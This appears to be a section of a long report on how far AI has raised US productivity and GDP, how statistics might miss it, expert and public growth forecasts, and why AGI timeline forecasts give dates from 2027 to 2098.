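The Census figure comes from *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026). The survey asks firms whether they used AI in the last two weeks and counts every firm equally, regardless of size. Larger firms generally use AI more, which is why the rate was 32 percent when Korinek and colleagues weighted it by employment. The 69 percent figure comes from nearly 6,000 senior executives, according to American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. An executive may answer yes if only one department uses AI.

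The Census Bureau changed its survey method in late 2025, as Gowder notes in a summary of Allen's work, so figures from before and after the change are not directly comparable. For example, if a new question counts firms that use AI only for bookkeeping and the old one did not, the adoption rate would jump even if no firm changed what it did. Comparisons within the new series are safer. More than 20 percent of firms in the new series expected to be using AI in the first half of 2026.

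The share of workers using generative AI rose from 31 to 41 percent in a year, according to Realtid. Hours of AI use are the most useful measure for estimating productivity, because AI can only speed up work that people use it for. Realtid reports an estimate that AI has so far added 0.25 to 0.5 points to productivity growth.

A rough calculation with the formula from the task-based estimates gives a similar result. Labour's share of income is 0.6, people use AI in 6 percent of working hours, and Korinek and colleagues use a saving of 0.30 to 0.45 for 2026. Multiplying these gives a rise in TFP of 1.1 to 1.6 percent, or 0.4 to 0.5 percentage points a year over the three years after ChatGPT's release. Using Korinek and colleagues' lower estimate, that AI does about 1.4 percent of all work, the rise is only about 0.1 points a year. Neither rise would stand out in the national statistics, so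 unremarkable figures do not contradict the gains that researchers have measured in trials.

Executives also report gains. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at typical US firms for the Federal Reserve Banks of Atlanta and Richmond. Their paper, *AI, Productivity, and Work*, describes adoption as widespread but shallow. The reported gains exceed 2 percent in finance and high-skill services, according to a Czech summary of the survey in Patria.cz's *Víkendář*. However, the measured gains were smaller than those the executives perceived. Executives may be overestimating the benefit, as the developers in METR's first trial did, or better products and marketing may take time to bring in revenue. The survey cannot distinguish these explanations.

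Firms that had not invested in AI in 2025 gave reasons such as outdated technology, a lack of skilled staff, worries about data misuse and doubts about what AI can do. A more capable model would directly address the last reason but do less about the others.

### What GDP leaves out

GDP excludes some benefits of AI by design. If someone uses a free chatbot to write a letter that a lawyer would have charged $300 for, they still get the letter, but GDP is $300 lower unless the money or the lawyer's time goes to something else. GDP also leaves out the benefits of most other uses at home, such as planning meals or helping children with homework. These benefits improve people's welfare, but they would not count towards a definition of transformative AI based on GDP growth.

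Other gains belong in GDP but are hard to measure. Soto and colleagues note that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue, so falling prices can distort the figures. For example, a law firm might review 100 contracts at $1,000 each without AI and 150 at $500 each with it, so its revenue would fall from $100,000 to $75,000. Adjusting revenue with a correct price index would show output rising 50 percent, while using an index that missed the price cut entirely would show it falling 25 percent.

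Changes in quality cause a similar problem. Carollo and colleagues suggest that some of the rise in software prices may reflect new AI features. If a program costs 10 percent more because it does more, statisticians should count at least part of the increase as extra output. If they treat it all as inflation, they understate growth. Software prices can noticeably change the national figure, as the third-quarter revision shows.

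How firms pay for AI also makes its effect harder to trace. Most rent it through subscriptions, which they usually record as a running cost, not as investment. Another Patria.cz article on the executive survey reports that extra capital per worker accounts for only about 15 percent of the short-term productivity gain attributed to AI. When a bank buys an AI subscription as an input to its services, any gain may appear as higher productivity in banking, and nothing in the accounts connects it to AI. The time staff spend learning to use AI is also mostly not recorded as investment, as in the J-curve.

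These measurement problems could hide a modest gain, but they are unlikely to hide a boom for long. Suppose firms spend 1 percent of staff time preparing for AI and statisticians count none of that work as output. Measured output is then about 1 percent too low, but if the share stays the same the next year, measured growth is correct. To hide an extra point of growth every year, the uncounted output would have to rise by about 1 percent of total output every year. Growth of 15 percent a year, as in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, would be visible even in poor statistics.

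### How long a small effect takes to detect

Productivity growth varies from year to year for many reasons, so economists have to average several years to see a small change. If growth typically varies by σ points around its trend and the variation in one year is independent of the next, the average over n years has a standard error of σ/√n. A common rule treats an effect as distinguishable from chance when it is at least two standard errors from zero. The number of years this takes is

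n = (2σ ÷ effect)²

If σ is 1 point, an AI effect of 0.3 points a year takes (2 ÷ 0.3)², or about 44 years, to detect, while an effect of 1.5 points takes about two years. The σ of 1 point is an assumption. Recessions or a pandemic can make σ larger, so the table also gives results for a σ of 1.5 points.

The formula treats the trend without AI as known. In practice, economists estimate it from earlier years, which adds uncertainty. The last column assumes they use the 12 years from 2007 to 2019.

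| AI's effect, points a year | Known trend, σ = 1 | Known trend, σ = 1.5 | Trend estimated from 12 years, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 44 years | 100 years | never |
| 0.7 | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The first row reads "never" because 12 years of data leave the old trend uncertain by about 0.3 points. Economists cannot identify an effect smaller than about 0.6 points by comparing later data with that period alone, however long they wait.

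The pickup in productivity growth since 2019 is a real example of the same problem. Growth has been 0.7 points higher for less than seven years. With σ at 1, the standard error of the difference is about 0.5 points, so the pickup is about one and a half standard errors from zero. By this test, chance could explain it, and economists who disagree about whether AI caused it are debating a change that may not last.

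Revisions add to the difficulty. In August 2026, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) put second-quarter growth at 1.5 percent. A month later, BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026) put it at 2.2 percent. This revision and the third-quarter one raised growth over the year by about 0.4 points, more than a 0.3-point AI effect. BEA will publish another estimate for the third quarter on 23 December.

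A growing effect becomes detectable much sooner than a constant small one. Suppose annual growth varies around a known trend with a standard deviation of 1 point, and AI adds 0.1 points in its first year and twice as much each year after that. In the fifth year it adds 1.6 points, but the five-year average is only 0.6, which is less than two standard errors above the trend. In the sixth year the average passes 1 point and the effect becomes detectable. National statistics could therefore look ordinary until shortly before they show a large change.

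Comparing industries may give an earlier warning, because the effects of a recession or an oil shock that hits every industry partly cancel out. Soto and colleagues suggest watching for a widening gap in productivity growth between industries with high and low exposure to AI. A wider gap would be harder to explain by data centre construction alone, though it would not prove that AI was the cause, since these industries could have diverged for other reasons.

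## Surveys of economists, AI experts and forecasters on growth

Researchers have also surveyed people about how much AI will add to growth, because national statistics can't yet show this. In the most detailed survey, economists expected AI to improve a great deal by 2030 and US growth to stay close to its recent rate. Even when they were told to assume that AI would surpass people at most tasks, their typical forecast was growth of under 4 percent a year.

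*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports this survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample has 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 401 members of the US public and 38 superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. Respondents took about eight hours on average to answer all the questions.

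### Three levels of AI progress

Respondents gave a probability to each of three scenarios for 2030. They then forecast the US economy, first without assuming any scenario and then assuming each one in turn.

| Scenario | Research | Freelance software work | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Does half the jobs that take an experienced person a day | Unload dishwashers in some homes |
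| Moderate | Makes rapid advances in solar cells in automated laboratories | Does almost all the jobs that take five days | Wash dishes as fast as people |
| Rapid | Cuts years of research to months or days | Surpasses all freelance engineers | Help in any home or factory |

A capability counted only if AI could provide it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenarios therefore cover the first two of the six steps from a milestone to a statistic, but not adoption. Karger and colleagues told respondents that regulation, social norms or integration problems could delay the use of such systems.

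On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6 percent chance, the moderate one 47.4 percent and the rapid one 14.0 percent. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6 percent, and the public gave it 18.1 percent. Economists disagreed widely, with a quarter of them giving the slow scenario less than about 17 percent and another quarter giving it 60 percent or more.

### The growth forecasts

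In the table, "2030" means average annual growth from 2025 to 2029, and "2050" means the average from 2045 to 2049. All the figures are medians.

| Group | Overall, 2030 | Overall, 2050 | Rapid progress, 2030 | Rapid progress, 2050 (80% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0) |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0) |
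| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1) |

Each range runs from the group's median 10th percentile to its median 90th percentile, so it shows how unsure a typical respondent was. The economists' range for 2030 under rapid progress was 1.2 to 5.5 percent. These ranges leave out much of the disagreement between respondents. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full distributions, the top of the range for 2050 rose from 7.0 to 8.4 percent.

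An overall forecast of 2.5 percent may look odd beside a 61 percent chance of moderate or rapid progress. It follows from the forecasts for each scenario, though, because economists expected 2.0 percent growth with slow progress and only 2.6 percent with moderate progress. Weighting the three medians by their average probabilities gives

(0.386 × 2.0) + (0.474 × 2.6) + (0.140 × 3.3) = 2.5

This is still higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues used for comparison, which were between 1.9 and 2.1 percent.

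The economists' forecast for rapid progress is low compared with the Anthropic Institute's model. Averaged over five years, growth in that model's modest, substantial and extreme scenarios is about 2.3, 3.6 and 7.9 percent a year. The extreme scenario's 15.4 percent growth is for the last year only. Even when they assumed that AI would surpass people at most tasks, the economists forecast slightly less growth than the substantial scenario, in which AI does only 12 percent of all work by 2030.

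Economists did expect large changes in other areas. Their median forecast was that if AI progress was rapid, 55 percent of adults would be working or looking for work in 2050, down from 62.6 percent in 2025. If progress was slow, they forecast 59.2 percent, so they attributed a little over half of the fall in the rapid scenario to AI.

### Reasons for expecting ordinary growth

Respondents also explained their forecasts in writing. Economists most often mentioned slow and uneven adoption, and compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers. Some expected an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars or climate change to offset part of AI's contribution. Others pointed to the years it takes to build power plants and data centres and to expand chip supply. This last objection still applies despite the rule about cost, because AI could be cheap per task and still not be available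 in the quantity the whole economy would need.

Other reasons applied specifically to rapid progress. A few economists thought that mass withdrawal from work, social unrest or an AI-caused catastrophe might reduce GDP. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary from the Forecasting Research Institute, where several of the researchers work, adds that some doubted any developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts mostly expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh all these obstacles.

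The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas make a similar case against very fast growth in an essay described by Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*. They point out that a world ten times richer in 15 years would have to grow 16.6 percent a year, and would be a hundred times richer in 30 years. Moll lists five conditions for such growth:

- AI spreads much faster than earlier technologies did.
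- People keep spending on the things that AI makes cheap.
- Demand keeps up with the additional output.
- No major cyber incident destroys trust and investment.
- AI improves itself through automated research.

The first condition is the most important, and it is the reason economists in the survey gave most often. The last is not strictly necessary, since some growth models with full automation reach explosive growth without it.

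Moll suspects that people in the AI industry expect explosive growth because they extrapolate from their own industry to the whole economy. The AI experts in the survey forecast higher growth than the economists, but their median for 2050 was 5.3 percent, far below 16.6 percent.

### The variance decomposition

People may disagree about growth because they expect different AI systems, or because they expect the same systems to have different effects. Karger and colleagues tried to measure how much each contributes to the disagreement.

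Economists' growth forecasts can differ because they disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is or about how much it would raise growth. Two hypothetical economists, A and B, both expect growth of 2.5 percent without rapid progress and 3.5 percent with it, but A gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance and B gives it 30 percent. Their overall forecasts are 2.6 and 2.8 percent. Two others, C and D, both give rapid progress a 20 percent chance and expect 2.5 percent growth without it, but C expects 3 percent growth with it and D expects 8 percent. Their overall forecasts are 2.6 and 3.6 percent, a gap five times as large as the one between A and B.

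Karger and colleagues fitted a probability distribution to each economist's answers, pooled the distributions, and divided the variance of the result into four parts.

| Source of variance in economists' growth forecasts | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
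| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.3% |

More than four fifths of the variance in the growth forecasts is ordinary uncertainty. The rest is disagreement, nearly all of it about how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario. Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about the economic effects of capable AI, and much less about the pace of AI progress.

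Two other findings support them. Economists who gave rapid AI progress an above-average probability predicted only slightly higher growth than the others did. A separate expert panel in February 2026 gave rapid progress higher probabilities than the main sample did, but its economic forecasts were about the same.

The figure of 0.3 percent needs careful interpretation, however. Disagreement about probabilities contributes roughly

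(extra growth from rapid progress)² × (variance of the probabilities that economists gave)

Economists in this survey expect rapid AI progress to add only about one percentage point to growth, so the first factor is close to 1. If they had expected it to add 5.4 points, as in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, the same spread of probabilities would have contributed about 29 times as much variance. The pace of AI progress matters little to these forecasts largely because most respondents expect its economic effect to be small.

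The method also counts some disagreement about capabilities as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues merged the slow and moderate scenarios because they had collected full ranges only for rapid progress and the overall forecast. Economists disagreed most about the chance of slow progress, and merging the scenarios puts that disagreement in the second row of the table. The effect is probably small. Expected growth differs by 0.6 points between the two scenarios, and the probabilities have a standard deviation of about 0.3, so the contribution is roughly 0.6² × 0.3² = 0.03. That is about 1.5 percent of the total variance of 2.2, still far below 16.1 percent.

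Different interpretations of the rapid scenario are harder to correct for. Economists may have imagined anything from AI that barely meets the description to AI far beyond it. Judging by the written answers, respondents who departed from the description usually assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. Karger and colleagues believe that these departures had a limited effect. But physical work is one of the main bottlenecks in growth models, so respondents who disagreed about robotics could easily forecast different growth for the same scenario.

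### Cunningham's opposite conclusion

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compares 14 published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth. They range from 0.07 percentage points (Acemoglu) to 30 (Epoch AI's GATE model). Karger and colleagues quote Cunningham's conclusion: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." In his view, forecasters differ mainly in how capable they expect AI to become, and much less in how fast they expect it to spread or how well they think its output can replace human work.

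Only two of the 14 estimates exceed 3 points a year: GATE and a 2024 model by Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which AI automates all work within 20 years and growth reaches 18 percent. Both models' figures are total growth rates, so the extra growth is slightly lower. Cunningham's conclusion fits the gap between these two estimates and the rest well. Acemoglu assumed that AI would affect 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years, and he could not have arrived at 0.07 if he had assumed full automation.

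The conclusion fits the other 12 estimates, which run from 0.07 to 2.8, less well. Most of them concern AI much like the systems of 2023 and 2024. They also differ because of economic assumptions, such as which uses are profitable and how fast firms adopt them. Not all the estimates are independent, since economists at the Bank for International Settlements took their assumption of 1.5 points a year from two of the other studies in the table.

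Cunningham therefore mostly studied a different disagreement from Karger and colleagues. Cunningham compared the results of models, which may differ from what the models' creators believe. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, has said that he doesn't expect US growth to average 30 percent over the next ten years. Karger and colleagues compared people's beliefs, and hardly anyone in their sample expected growth near the two highest estimates. The middle half of economists forecast growth of between 2.9 and 4.5 percent for 2030 under rapid AI progress.

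The survey contradicts one part of Cunningham's view. When economists assumed very capable AI, their median growth forecast rose only from 2.5 to 3.3 percent. If people disagreed only about AI, it should have risen much closer to the high estimates. Some in the industry hold the same combination of beliefs. Nolan reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects AI to keep improving very fast but to spread through the economy more slowly than most people assume.

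### Whether respondents accepted the rapid scenario

This argument depends on economists having really imagined a world with rapid progress. The median economist gave that scenario a 10 percent chance, and people who think a scenario is unlikely may just raise their usual forecast a little. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have stayed too close to past growth rates because the survey page displayed those rates prominently.

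Some answers suggest that this happened. Economists were asked to assume AI that surpasses all freelance software engineers, paralegals and clerical workers, yet they expected white-collar jobs to make up about 20 percent of the labour force in 2050, almost the same as in 2025. Their rankings of which occupations would grow by 2030 were also nearly the same in the overall forecast and the rapid scenario. However, each person ranked only ten occupations, so a real difference could be hard to detect.

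Other answers suggest they took the scenario seriously. They became less certain about growth, with the standard deviation of the pooled forecasts for 2030 rising from 1.5 to 2.0 points. They also expected a large fall in labour force participation.

The adoption forecasts help explain how economists could accept the rapid-progress scenario and still expect little growth. In that scenario, they expected people to use generative AI in 24.2 percent of working hours in 2030 and 62 percent in 2050. If use follows an S-shaped curve and eventually reaches all working hours, it would take about 54 years to rise from 10 to 90 percent. Electric motors took about 31 years to make the same rise in American factories.

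The growth forecast for 2030 is roughly consistent with such slow adoption. The estimate for 2024 was 3.35 percent of working hours, so use would rise by about 21 percentage points. With labour's share at 0.6 and a log saving of 0.45 per task, the gain in TFP is

0.6 × 0.21 × 0.45 = 0.057

or about 1.1 points a year over five years. Economists expected TFP to grow 2.0 percent a year under rapid progress, about one point more than its recent rate. However, the calculation covers only people working with AI. In the rapid scenario, AI could do much of the work alone, and a firm that no longer needed a clerk would have no working hours to count.

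AI adoption may also be rising faster than economists expected. Overall, they forecast that AI would be used in 10.1 percent of working hours in 2030, but the estimated share was already just under 6 percent in late 2025. If the two figures are comparable and use keeps rising at the same pace, it will pass 10 percent in 2027 or 2028.

### Low response rates and capped answers

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 economists and AI experts. Of these, 147 (3 percent) completed the survey, and 121 of those met the criteria for the final sample. The response rate was 70 percent among superforecasters and 29 percent among the public.

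The economists who took part were younger, less experienced and more often European than those invited. Just two came from the group of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates. Karger and colleagues adjusted the results for experience and region, which made little difference. They could not adjust for opinions about AI, and economists willing to spend eight hours on the subject may have unusual opinions about it.

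If the sample were random, the economists' median forecast for 2030 under rapid progress would have a standard error of only about 0.2 percentage points. Bias from who chose to answer could be larger, but it is unlikely to hide a majority who expect explosive growth, because the median would pass 10 percent only if more than half of economists expected at least that much.

The pooled results also treat any growth rate above 10 percent as 10 percent, although some experts forecast growth well above that. This cap matters most for AI experts, whose pooled distribution for 2050 under rapid progress puts about 10 percent of its probability above the cap, compared with about 5 percent for economists.

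A cap keeps a few extreme answers from dominating the variance. Suppose 49 of 50 economists expect growth of 3.5 percent and one expects 30 percent. The variance is 13.8 without the cap and 0.8 with it. Disagreement about economic effects would probably look even larger without the cap, so the cap is unlikely to have produced the main result. It does reduce the influence of the views that Cunningham's two highest estimates represent, but it doesn't affect the medians.

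### What US adults expect

For their scenario paper, Korinek and colleagues commissioned a survey of 10,980 US adults, which ran from 11 to 23 August 2026. Respondents predicted which of eight tasks AI will do as well as a skilled professional by 2030, how widely people will use it, how much time it will save, how often it will work alone, and how long displaced workers will need to find a new job. Korinek and colleagues entered these answers into their growth model rather than asking respondents to forecast growth.

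The median respondent expects AI to be able to do six of the eight tasks, people to use it for 40 percent of the work it can do, and each task to take about a third less time. According to Anthropic's interactive web page *What will our economic future look like?*, the typical answers imply that GDP in 2030 will be 10 percent higher than it would be without AI. About 10 percent of respondents hold views that match the extreme scenario.

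A GDP gain of 10 percent corresponds to average growth of about 4 percent a year from 2025 to 2029. When Karger and colleagues asked the public directly, the median forecast for the same period was 2.4 percent. The surveys had different samples, and AI improved in the months between them, but the form of the question probably matters too. Someone can believe that AI will do many tasks quickly without working out the effect on GDP. A direct question also lets people allow for obstacles that the model omits, such as weak demand or political resistance.

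The result also depends on how Korinek and colleagues converted the answers into shares of work. The eight tasks range from writing routine business emails to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, and they counted all eight together as 95 percent of cognitive work. Six of the eight therefore count as about 71 percent of cognitive work, or 44 percent of all work. But nobody knows whether AI that could do those six tasks could do that much of the cognitive work in the economy.

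Expectations also vary widely around the median. About 30 percent of respondents think AI will save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49 percent think it will cut the time at least in half. The task-based formula would give a TFP gain of 0.2 percent by 2030 using the lower-quartile answers on capability, use and time saved, and about 22 percent using the upper-quartile answers.

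## Why timeline forecasts give different dates

In the growth surveys, researchers named a year and a level of AI progress and asked for a growth rate. Timeline forecasters instead estimate when a given event will happen. Their best-known dates now range from 2027 to 2098, but most of these dates are for different events, and some forecasts are almost two years older than others.

### The current forecasts

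The newest forecast, from the AI Futures Project, is that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 10 November 2026). In April 2026, the project's median dates for an automated coder were mid-2028 (Daniel Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Eli Lifland). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the August revision, moved the group's dates slightly earlier. In it, a third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, gave the automated coder a 60 percent chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80 percent chance by January 2035. AI that replaces human researchers would have to write their code too, so the November forecast implies that an automated coder will probably also exist by the end of 2027.

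OpenAI's March 2028 date for an automated researcher is a target. Chief executive Sam Altman called it an "internal goal" and said the company might completely fail to meet it, according to the Romanian news site HotNews (*Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*, 2026).

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round of the survey that Grace and colleagues ran in 2023. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. The survey's dates below come from a report on the results by the Hungarian business site Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a panel that answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Metaculus is a website that combines anyone's predictions, and its dates come from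 its list of AGI questions on 26 July 2026.

| Forecaster | Event | Main test | Condition | Date | Forecast made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Automated coder | An AI company would give up its human software engineers before it gave up AI for coding | Fastest technically feasible pace (stated from August) | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) | April 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | A company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human team without AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Probably 2027 | November 2026 |
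| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts | Better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | As above | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Automated researcher | The company's own judgement | None, since it is a target | March 2028 | October 2025, kept in September 2026 |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | One system passes four set tests | None | August 2028 | July 2026 |
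| Metaculus | First general AI | One system passes four harder tests, one of them physical | None | October 2032 | July 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AGI | Most panellists agree that AI beats 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | AGI arrives before 2100 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | April–May 2026 |
| AI Impacts | High-level machine intelligence | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues without major disruption | 2042 | December 2024 |
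| AI Impacts | Full automation of labour | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | None | 2098 | December 2024 |

### Medians, modes and conditions

Most of these dates are medians, meaning the forecaster thinks the event is as likely to happen before the date as after it. The forecaster's most likely year, the mode, is often earlier. Suppose someone gives an event a 5 percent chance of happening in 2026, 15 percent in 2027, 13 percent in 2028, 11 percent in 2029 and 9 percent in 2030, with the rest spread thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the total first passes 50 percent.

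The difference between a forecaster's most likely year and their median caused confusion about *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which described AI companies automating their research in that year. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. News headlines often move even further from the median. In November 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) ran under a headline saying that superintelligent AI may arrive "as soon as next year". Someone can say this about an event while giving it only a 10 percent chance of happening next year.

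The experts' median date for AGI in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, 2050, is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The panel's median chance of that is 80 percent, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. The overall chance reaches 50 percent later, when the conditional chance reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5 percent. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of two separate questions.

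The AI Futures Project's condition has the opposite effect. Its forecasters used to differ on whether to allow for governments slowing AI down, and agreed only in August 2026 to exclude that possibility. If a treaty stopped development for five years, the group's forecast would not be wrong, but it would have misled anyone who used it to plan for actual events.

### Resolution criteria

The resolution criteria of a forecast are the rules for deciding whether the event has happened. Metaculus has the most specific ones. To count as weakly general AI, a single system must pass a fairly easy version of the Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics part of the SAT (a US university entrance exam) and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from limited play. To count as the first general AI system, a system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which questioners try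 to expose it as a machine, answer a broad set of exam questions, solve programming problems and assemble a detailed model car.

Such criteria reduce arguments about the outcome, but some of the tests have little to do with economic value. A company could automate most office work, and the question would still stay open if the company never connected its system to a robot that builds model cars. A system could also learn the video game without raising GDP.

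The AI Futures Project's criteria are closer to economic value but harder to check. No company has to choose between its engineers and its AI, so outsiders would have to guess which it would choose. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves the decision to its panel. This avoids setting a test that turns out to be too easy, but a majority of the panel might not agree that AGI exists until some time after a suitable system does.

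Some researchers think AGI already exists under a looser definition. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian article, describes a poll of 103 researchers that the publication Cybernews ran in October 2026. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the respondents, 22.3 percent said it existed, 24.3 percent expected it within two years and 19.4 percent in three to five years. The median answer is three to five years, compared with more than twenty for the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. The poll is small, but much of the difference is probably because "a wide range" of tasks is a less demanding standard than every non-physical occupation.

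Google DeepMind has proposed levels of AGI to deal with this problem. In METR's summary, these run from "Emerging", which matches unskilled people, to "Superhuman", which outperforms every skilled person. The 2023 paper put ChatGPT on the lowest level. Someone who says AGI arrived in 2022 and someone who expects it in 2050 may therefore agree about the technology but use "AGI" for different levels.

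Definitions can also change as people repeat a forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports the 2023 survey's median of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence, which it describes as AI that can do the work of most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The survey's definition covers every task and is much harder to meet. A reader of the review could conclude that researchers expected the easier milestone to take until 2047.

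### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts got very different dates from two questions that seem to be about nearly the same achievement. The median date was 2042 for machines able to do every task and 2098 for machines able to do every occupation, a gap of 56 years, compared with 69 years in 2023.

An occupation consists mostly of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people in 2042, it is hard to see which occupation they still could not do in 2097. Both the order of the two dates and the size of the gap are therefore odd.

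In *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, some participants answered the question about tasks and others answered the one about occupations. AI Impacts divided a single sample at random, so the two groups should have had similar views. With hundreds of people in each group, chance is unlikely to explain the 56-year gap between their answers.

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes it, but they discuss several possibilities:

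- Respondents may see an occupation as more than a set of tasks. A judge, for instance, also has authority that people may not want to give to a machine.
- Respondents asked about occupations first had to date the automation of particular jobs, which may have made them think about the hardest ones.
- Only those asked about tasks had to assume that scientific work would continue without major disruption.
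- Some may have read the question about occupations as requiring adoption.

If the last explanation is right, part of the gap is an adoption lag. Nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes. A new survey could test them by giving both groups the same assumption about disruption, or by leaving out the questions about particular jobs.

Forecast dates also depend on how the question is asked. AI Impacts asked some people for the year in which an event would reach a given probability, and others for its probability by a given year. Those asked for probabilities may not give a year for 50 percent, so analysts have to infer one. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that this requires judgement about which curve to fit to each person's answers and how to combine the curves.

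Suppose a respondent gives full automation of labour a 5 percent chance within 10 years and 20 percent within 20. A Weibull curve, a common choice for modelling the time until an event, passes through both points and reaches 50 percent after 34 years, while a log-normal curve through the same points takes 41. The method of combining respondents' answers also affects the forecast. If three respondents put the chance by 2040 at 20, 45 and 97 percent, the average is 54 percent and the median is 45, so the event is more likely than not by 2040 according to the average but not the median.

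These choices can move a date by several years, but the wording of the question moves it by decades. A single date from the survey is therefore weak evidence of when AI will reach human level. Changes between rounds are more informative because the wording stayed almost the same, and they show that respondents have come to expect these events sooner. The median date for every task was 2061 in the 2016 округ round, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The date for every occupation also moved about 18 years earlier between the last two rounds.

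AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, but received only 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because their employers publish less than they used to. The answers also predate the coding agents and research systems of 2025 and 2026.

### Forecasts defined by growth

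Some forecasters define advanced AI by its effect on the economy rather than by a list of abilities. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, or 20 to 30 percent a year, if people used it everywhere it was profitable. In 2022 she moved her median date for it from about 2050 to about 2040. Both forecasts are now old, but the definition is still influential.

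The phrase "if people used it" makes this a forecast about capability and cost. Software could meet Cotra's definition in a year when the economy grew only 3 percent because few people had installed it yet. Many people who quote her without that phrase treat her dates as forecasts of the growth itself.

METR's list of AGI definitions includes a benchmark of 10 percent growth a year, which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, suggested in February 2025. This benchmark does not have Cotra's condition, so meeting it takes all six steps from a milestone to a statistic. Its threshold is at most half of Cotra's, but it could take longer to reach because it includes the delay at every step.

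Tom Davidson's 2023 model, also written for Open Philanthropy, estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their value in the 2020 economy, to being able to readily automate all of them. "Readily" means the automation would be profitable and organisations could complete it within a year if they made it a priority.

In the model, AI can do more tasks as the effective compute used to train it grows. Effective compute is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Davidson's central assumption is that automating all cognitive tasks takes about 10,000 times as much effective compute as automating 20 percent of them. If effective compute grew tenfold every year, going from 20 percent to all of them would take four years. But AI that can do 20 percent of cognitive tasks also speeds up research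 and attracts investment, so the growth accelerates. Davidson's median estimate for this interval was about three years, with a 25 percent chance of less than one year and a 20 percent chance of more than ten.

If AI went from being able to do a fifth of cognitive work to being able to do all of it in three years, firms would not have time to adopt the earlier systems widely. If use of those systems started at 1 percent of the suitable work and followed an S-shaped curve that took ten years to go from 10 to 90 percent, it would reach only about 4 percent after three years. AI able to do all cognitive work would then exist before the earlier systems had made much difference to GDP.

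### Kokotajlo's objection

Kokotajlo argues against using GDP to date AI progress mainly because the most important events may come before growth accelerates. He is concerned with the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to prevent a disaster. More capable AI would cause both this and faster growth, but the two would coincide only if they required similar abilities and followed them after similar delays.

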